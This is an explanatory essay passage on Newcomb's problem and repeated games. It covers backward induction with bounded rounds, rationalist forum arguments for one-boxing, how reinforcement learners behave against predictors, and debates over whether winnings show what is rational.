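No series played by humans goes on forever, and some philosophers argue that this is enough to restore backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Gregory Kavka in 1983, and John Carroll gave it mathematical form in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987). The players don't need to know which round will be last, as long as both know some number of rounds that the series cannot exceed, both know that they both know it, and so on.

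The encyclopedia's example is a shopkeeper and his customer. The shopkeeper cannot make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years, so the two will do business fewer than a trillion times. If they ever reached the trillionth sale, they would know it was the last and both would defect, and backward induction extends defection to every earlier sale. The argument holds however unlikely they are to get near that limit. Carroll concludes that such series have no cooperative equilibria, and he questions the importance of the ones theorists had found in infinite games.

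Spohn has a similar worry about δ. A constant continuation probability leaves some chance of exceeding any number of rounds, but he finds it plausible that we are all sure to play at most, say, a million times in our lives. With δ at 0.9, the chance of getting past a million rounds is less than 1 in 10^45,000. By Carroll's reasoning, replacing this chance with zero would end cooperation between perfectly rational players.

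Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, reply that Carroll gets his result by modeling the series as finite, which reduces it to an ordinary game of known length. They propose a model based on continuation probabilities instead. If the players know the probability of continuing after every round, and it never falls to zero, the number of rounds has no upper limit. If it does fall to zero after some round, the players know which round that is, so the series was never open-ended.

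Becker and Cudd also noticed that the induction can start without any limit on the number of rounds. Suppose the players know that the chance of a further round will eventually fall below 0.001 and stay there. From then on, with Newcomb's sums, no later reward could make up for forgoing the $1,000, so both will defect, and the argument runs back from there. As the encyclopedia observes, this is a lot to expect of a shopkeeper and his customer. Each would have to work out the exact day on which their future dealings become too unlikely to matter, and be sure that the other had reached the same answer.

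The trillion-sale limit looks more modest, but someone who had made almost a trillion purchases from one shopkeeper would have excellent grounds for doubting that he must die within a thousand years. The induction requires the players to keep believing in the limit in exactly the circumstances that would undermine it. Actual behavior also gives the argument little support, since people play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

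This dispute makes little difference to a player facing the copying predictor, which does not look ahead to the end. If she knows that there can be at most a million rounds, and δ stays above 0.001 until then, she one-boxes in every round before the millionth and takes both boxes in the millionth if she gets there. If the chance of another round shrinks as she grows older, she one-boxes while it is above 0.001 and takes both boxes once it falls below.

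## Rationalist arguments and programs that learn from repeated play

Causal and evidential decision theorists both one-box against a predictor known to copy the player's last choice, as long as later rounds matter enough. Writers on online rationalist forums such as LessWrong have tried to use this result to argue for one-boxing in the single-round problem. They also point to programs that learn by trial and error to one-box over repeated play.

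### From many rounds back to one

One forum argument starts from the impression that Newcomb's problem contains a loop, in which the player's choice determines the forecast, which determines what she is choosing between. The argument unrolls this loop into repeated rounds by replacing the forecast of each round's choice with her choice in the previous round. To keep the forecasts accurate, the player picks one act at the outset and a program performs it every round. The payoffs are now those of Lewis's dilemma, and the predictor plays tit-for-tat. A program that always cooperates earns far more against tit-for-tat than one that always defects, so the player should choose the one-boxing program. Returning to the original problem, the argument concludes that she should also one-box in a single round.

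The argument depends heavily on allowing only constant programs, which make the same choice in every round. A predictor that copies such a program's last choice is correct in every round after the first, so even this crude method looks like Newcomb's near-perfect predictor. But over a known ten rounds, a player who can vary her choices does better by one-boxing nine times and then taking both boxes. The argument excludes this plan, even though the tenth round is the one most like Newcomb's original problem, because no forecast follows it.

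Replacing the single-round game with the unrolled one also adds a causal link, because one-boxing now causes the predictor to fill the next box. The original game has only one round, and its box is already filled or empty when the player chooses. A causal theorist can therefore accept the argument's conclusions about the unrolled game and still two-box in the original. Perhaps the argument is about which program to install before the predictor looks, but many causal theorists already recommend preparing to one-box at that stage.

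A second forum argument grants, with some reluctance, that causal decision theory arguably copes with repeated cases. One reason for the reluctance involves impatient players. Suppose a player cares so little about later rounds that she values $1,000,000 in the next round less than $1,000 now. If the predictor's first forecast is fixed regardless of how she makes decisions, she is right to take both boxes. But if the predictor studies how she makes decisions before round one, she finds the opaque box empty in that round, while a player disposed to one-box finds $1,000,000 in it. Impatience cannot justify that loss, since she would have received the million immediately. This is a fair point, but it only reopens the dispute about the single-round problem.

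The second argument is mainly about single encounters. People constantly reveal how they make decisions through their faces, posture and tone of voice, and others act on what they notice. Reputation and a sense of honor or fairness probably developed among people who dealt with each other repeatedly, but they often serve people well with strangers too. In a job interview, for example, suppose a candidate who looks confident gets a job worth $100,000 whether she then acts boldly or timidly. One who looks shy gets nothing if she acts timidly, and loses the equivalent of $10 if she acts boldly and the interviewer laughs at her. Once she is in the room, acting timidly can't leave her worse off and may save her the $10. But a candidate who expects to act timidly looks shy, so she should resolve beforehand to act boldly.

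Forum critics replied that this depends on how the information reaches others. If a candidate looks shy because she dreads being laughed at, resolving to be bold will not change how she looks, and acting boldly will only cost her $10. A habit formed under repetition therefore helps in a single encounter only if it changes what others see. Unlike Schmidt-Petri's diagnosis, such a habit may explain why one-boxing appeals to people who know they will play only once, but it does not show that leaving $1,000 behind is rational after the predictor has finished observing the player.

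### What trial and error teaches

A program that learns by reinforcement needs no theory of rational choice. It estimates the payoff of each act, and after every round it moves the estimate for the act it chose partway toward the payoff it received. It usually chooses the act with the higher estimate but occasionally, at random, tries the other.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* says that almost any reasonable learner of this kind comes to one-box in the repeated problem. The thread is about functional decision theory, a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. The commenter finds the result remarkable because the learner superficially resembles a causal theorist. It treats its acts as causes of what it later observes, and nothing in its model causes the acts. But it infers causes from correlations, so it treats the link between choice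 and forecast as causal. The commenter does not extend the claim to every problem with a predictor. Learners of this kind fail in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after the player loses a coin toss, and would have rewarded her after a win only if she was disposed to pay. They fail because every payment looks like only a loss.

Earlier work reached similar conclusions. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that a player who repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems ends up choosing what evidential decision theory recommends. He calls the proof trivial. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard learning programs played versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and learned to choose the act with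 the highest expected utility.

The averages explain the result. Suppose the forecast matches the learner's actual choice 99% of the time, including the choices it makes at random. Its estimates then approach these values:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The learner one-boxes, and a few dozen tries of each act would normally be enough for it to learn the difference in payoff. But this requires the predictor to foresee the learner's random choices too. If the learner in effect tosses a coin to decide when to experiment, a predictor that has read its program knows how likely each act is, but not which one the learner will choose.

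Suppose the predictor knows only the learner's probability p of one-boxing, and fills the closed box with probability p. The chance of a full box is then p whichever act the learner takes. On average, one-boxing pays p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Learner's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
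| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

At every value of p, its probability of one-boxing, the learner estimates that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it drifts toward two-boxing. But each drop of one percentage point in p lowers its average payoff by $9,990, and it ends up with $1,000 a round.

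The drift would be slow with the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. At p = 0.9, the payoff from either act has a standard deviation of $300,000. The learner would need to try each act about 180,000 times before the $1,000 difference between them was as large as the standard error of the comparison.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied problems in which payoffs depend on the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each act, as well as on the act it takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. The probability that the predictor fills the closed box equals the learner's probability of one-boxing, so always one-boxing earns 10 a round and always two-boxing earns 5. They proved that if a learner keeps trying both acts, increasingly favors the one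 with the higher estimated payoff, and has accurate estimates in the long run, it can settle only on a policy whose acts are all best given that policy. They call such a policy strongly ratifiable. Always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in this problem, and always one-boxing is ruled out because a player with that policy would get 15 by taking both boxes.

A learner that stops experimenting can avoid this result. If it settles on one-boxing early and never tries two-boxing again, it cannot discover that two-boxing would pay more, so it keeps earning 10, more than a more thorough learner would.

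The theorem and the forum claim concern different predictors, so the theorem does not refute the claim. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the player cannot randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. They consider their version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can work out the probabilities of its choices even if it chooses at random. The claim about "almost any reasonable learner" is therefore too strong unless the predictor can also foresee the learner's experiments.

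The theorem also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a learner with no memory of earlier moves plays Lewis's version against a copy that always has the same policy but makes its own random draws. Each receives the million with probability p whichever move it makes, so the averages are the same as those in the table. As Bell and colleagues point out, a policy in such a symmetric game is ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, and in a single round of the dilemma only defection meets that condition. Playing a perfect copy doesn't help the learner, because the two can draw different moves from the same policy.

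### What the learner keeps track of

A record-based predictor gives the learner a causal reason to one-box, but not every learner can detect it. Suppose the predictor expects the learner to repeat its last choice, and the learner credits each payoff only to the act it took in that round. If it one-boxes with a steady probability p, the box is full with probability p whichever act it now takes, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better. To discover the benefit of one-boxing, it has to remember its last choice and also credit the next round's payoff to the present act. If it multiplies later payoffs by a discount factor for each round of delay, it learns to one-box when that factor exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as for δ.

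A learner can also reach one-boxing by attaching payoffs to whole policies instead of individual acts. If it one-boxes with probability 0.9 for a long stretch and then with probability 0.1, it finds that the first policy earns about nine times as much. Bell and colleagues note that earlier studies of learning in Newcomb-like problems usually took this approach and found that such learners arrive at the policy evidential decision theory favors.

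Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, also evaluate policies. Infra-Bayesian agents allow for uncertainty to which they can't assign probabilities, and choose the policy with the best worst-case result. In the Newcomb experiment, the open box holds $1 and the closed box $10 or nothing. A predictor of accuracy q reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and forecasts one-boxing with probability (2q − 1) × p + (1 − q). The average payoff is then

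10 × [(2q − 1) × p + (1 − q)] + (1 − p),

which rises with p when q exceeds 0.55. With Newcomb's sums, the threshold would be the familiar 0.5005. Aryal and colleagues varied q from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, one-boxing above 0.55 and two-boxing below it.

However, this agent had nothing to learn, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it calculated the best policy from them. Its success is also weaker evidence against causal theory than they suggest. In each round the agent chooses a policy, and the predictor reads it and fills the box accordingly. The choice of policy therefore affects the contents, so a causal theorist choosing among policies would make the same calculation. She would disagree only if she could reconsider after the predictor had read her policy.

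How a learner thinks can affect whether the box is filled. A commenter on *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* describes a repeated problem in which a weak predictor examines the player's internal state each round and fills the box only if a quick analysis confirms that she will one-box. A player whose reasoning is too complicated for this analysis gets an empty box even if she one-boxes. The commenter expects a suitably designed infra-Bayesian learner to learn to keep its reasoning simple enough to predict.

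### Do the winnings show what is rational?

One-boxers have long defended their choice on the grounds that they win more on average. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they have no choice between taking the million and leaving it.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), develops this reply with two players, Eva and Casey, who face the boxes every month. Eva one-boxes and becomes far richer than Casey, who two-boxes. Both forget each round and believe the next is the only one, so neither tries to influence later predictions. Suppose the predictor scans their brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. Eva then finds more full boxes because she has the property, and she gives up $1,000 each time by one-boxing. Wells compares her to a blue-eyed player whose closed box is usually full because an observer rewards blue eyes. If that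 player one-boxes, he will be richer than a green-eyed player who two-boxes, but nobody would credit his choice for the difference.

The comparison is imperfect because a learner could tell the two cases apart. A blue-eyed learner that tried both acts would find that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Evidential theorists who know their eye color also take both boxes. In the version with 99% accuracy, the same learner would find that one-boxing pays $979,000 more on average.

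The causal theorist replies that these averages reflect a correlation, not a causal influence. Suppose the learner one-boxes 10,000 times and two-boxes 10,000 times, and the forecasts are 99% accurate. It finds 9,900 full boxes when it one-boxes and 100 when it two-boxes. Among the rounds with a full box, two-boxing paid $1,000 more than one-boxing, and the same is true among the rounds with an empty box. One-boxing has the higher average only because the box was full in most of its rounds.

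The usual way to separate influence from correlation is to choose acts at random. If the predictor knows only the probability p of each choice, randomizing removes the correlation, and two-boxing comes out ahead. But if the predictor foresees even random choices, the correlation remains, and the choice would seem to affect the box by the usual standards of an experiment. The causal theorist has to rely on the facts that the predictor filled the box first and that causes do not work backwards. Newcomb's story entitles her to do so, but a learner that sees only acts and payoffs has no evidence for either.

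In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) has a two-boxer named Chloe pose a dilemma for anyone who uses long-run winnings to argue for one-boxing in a single round. If her choice in the first round changes later forecasts, she agrees that she should one-box, but that choice differs from the one in a single round. If it doesn't change them, the predictor could make every forecast before the first round. One-boxing would then be evidence that she faces a profitable series, but would not make it profitable. Either way, the long-run winnings give a causal theorist no reason to one-box in a single round.

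In *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021), Schwarz sides with the two-boxers but concedes that their way of comparing winnings also begs the question. Two-boxers compare players who have the same amount in front of them, whereas evidential theorists compare players who have the same information. Each side's comparison supports its own theory, and Schwarz knows of no neutral argument for either comparison.

Wells tries to avoid this difficulty with a problem in which a fair coin gives everyone the same opportunities. The coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a bill for $4,000, and the player may take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it free is always $3,000 better. Before choosing, the player can see a light whose state depends on both the contents and a forecast of her choice. An evidential theorist who saw the light would pay for the box, whether the light was on or off. She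 foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to see the light, then takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, a reply to Wells, distinguishes four decision problems that the example could describe and argues that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in all of them.

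A betting game that Schwarz takes from Frank Arntzenius gives a further reason not to treat a learner's final choice as a guide to rationality. The Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the player whether she will win it. A learner that averages each bet's payoffs separately for the two announcements will always bet on the Red Sox, because that bet wins $2 instead of $1 when the predictor announces a win and loses $1 instead of $2 when it announces a loss. Evidential theory recommends the same choice, which loses 70 cents a round on average. Causal theorists always bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents a round on average. A learner that compared only the policies of always backing one team would also bet on the Yankees, although in Newcomb's problem the same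 method leads it to one-box.
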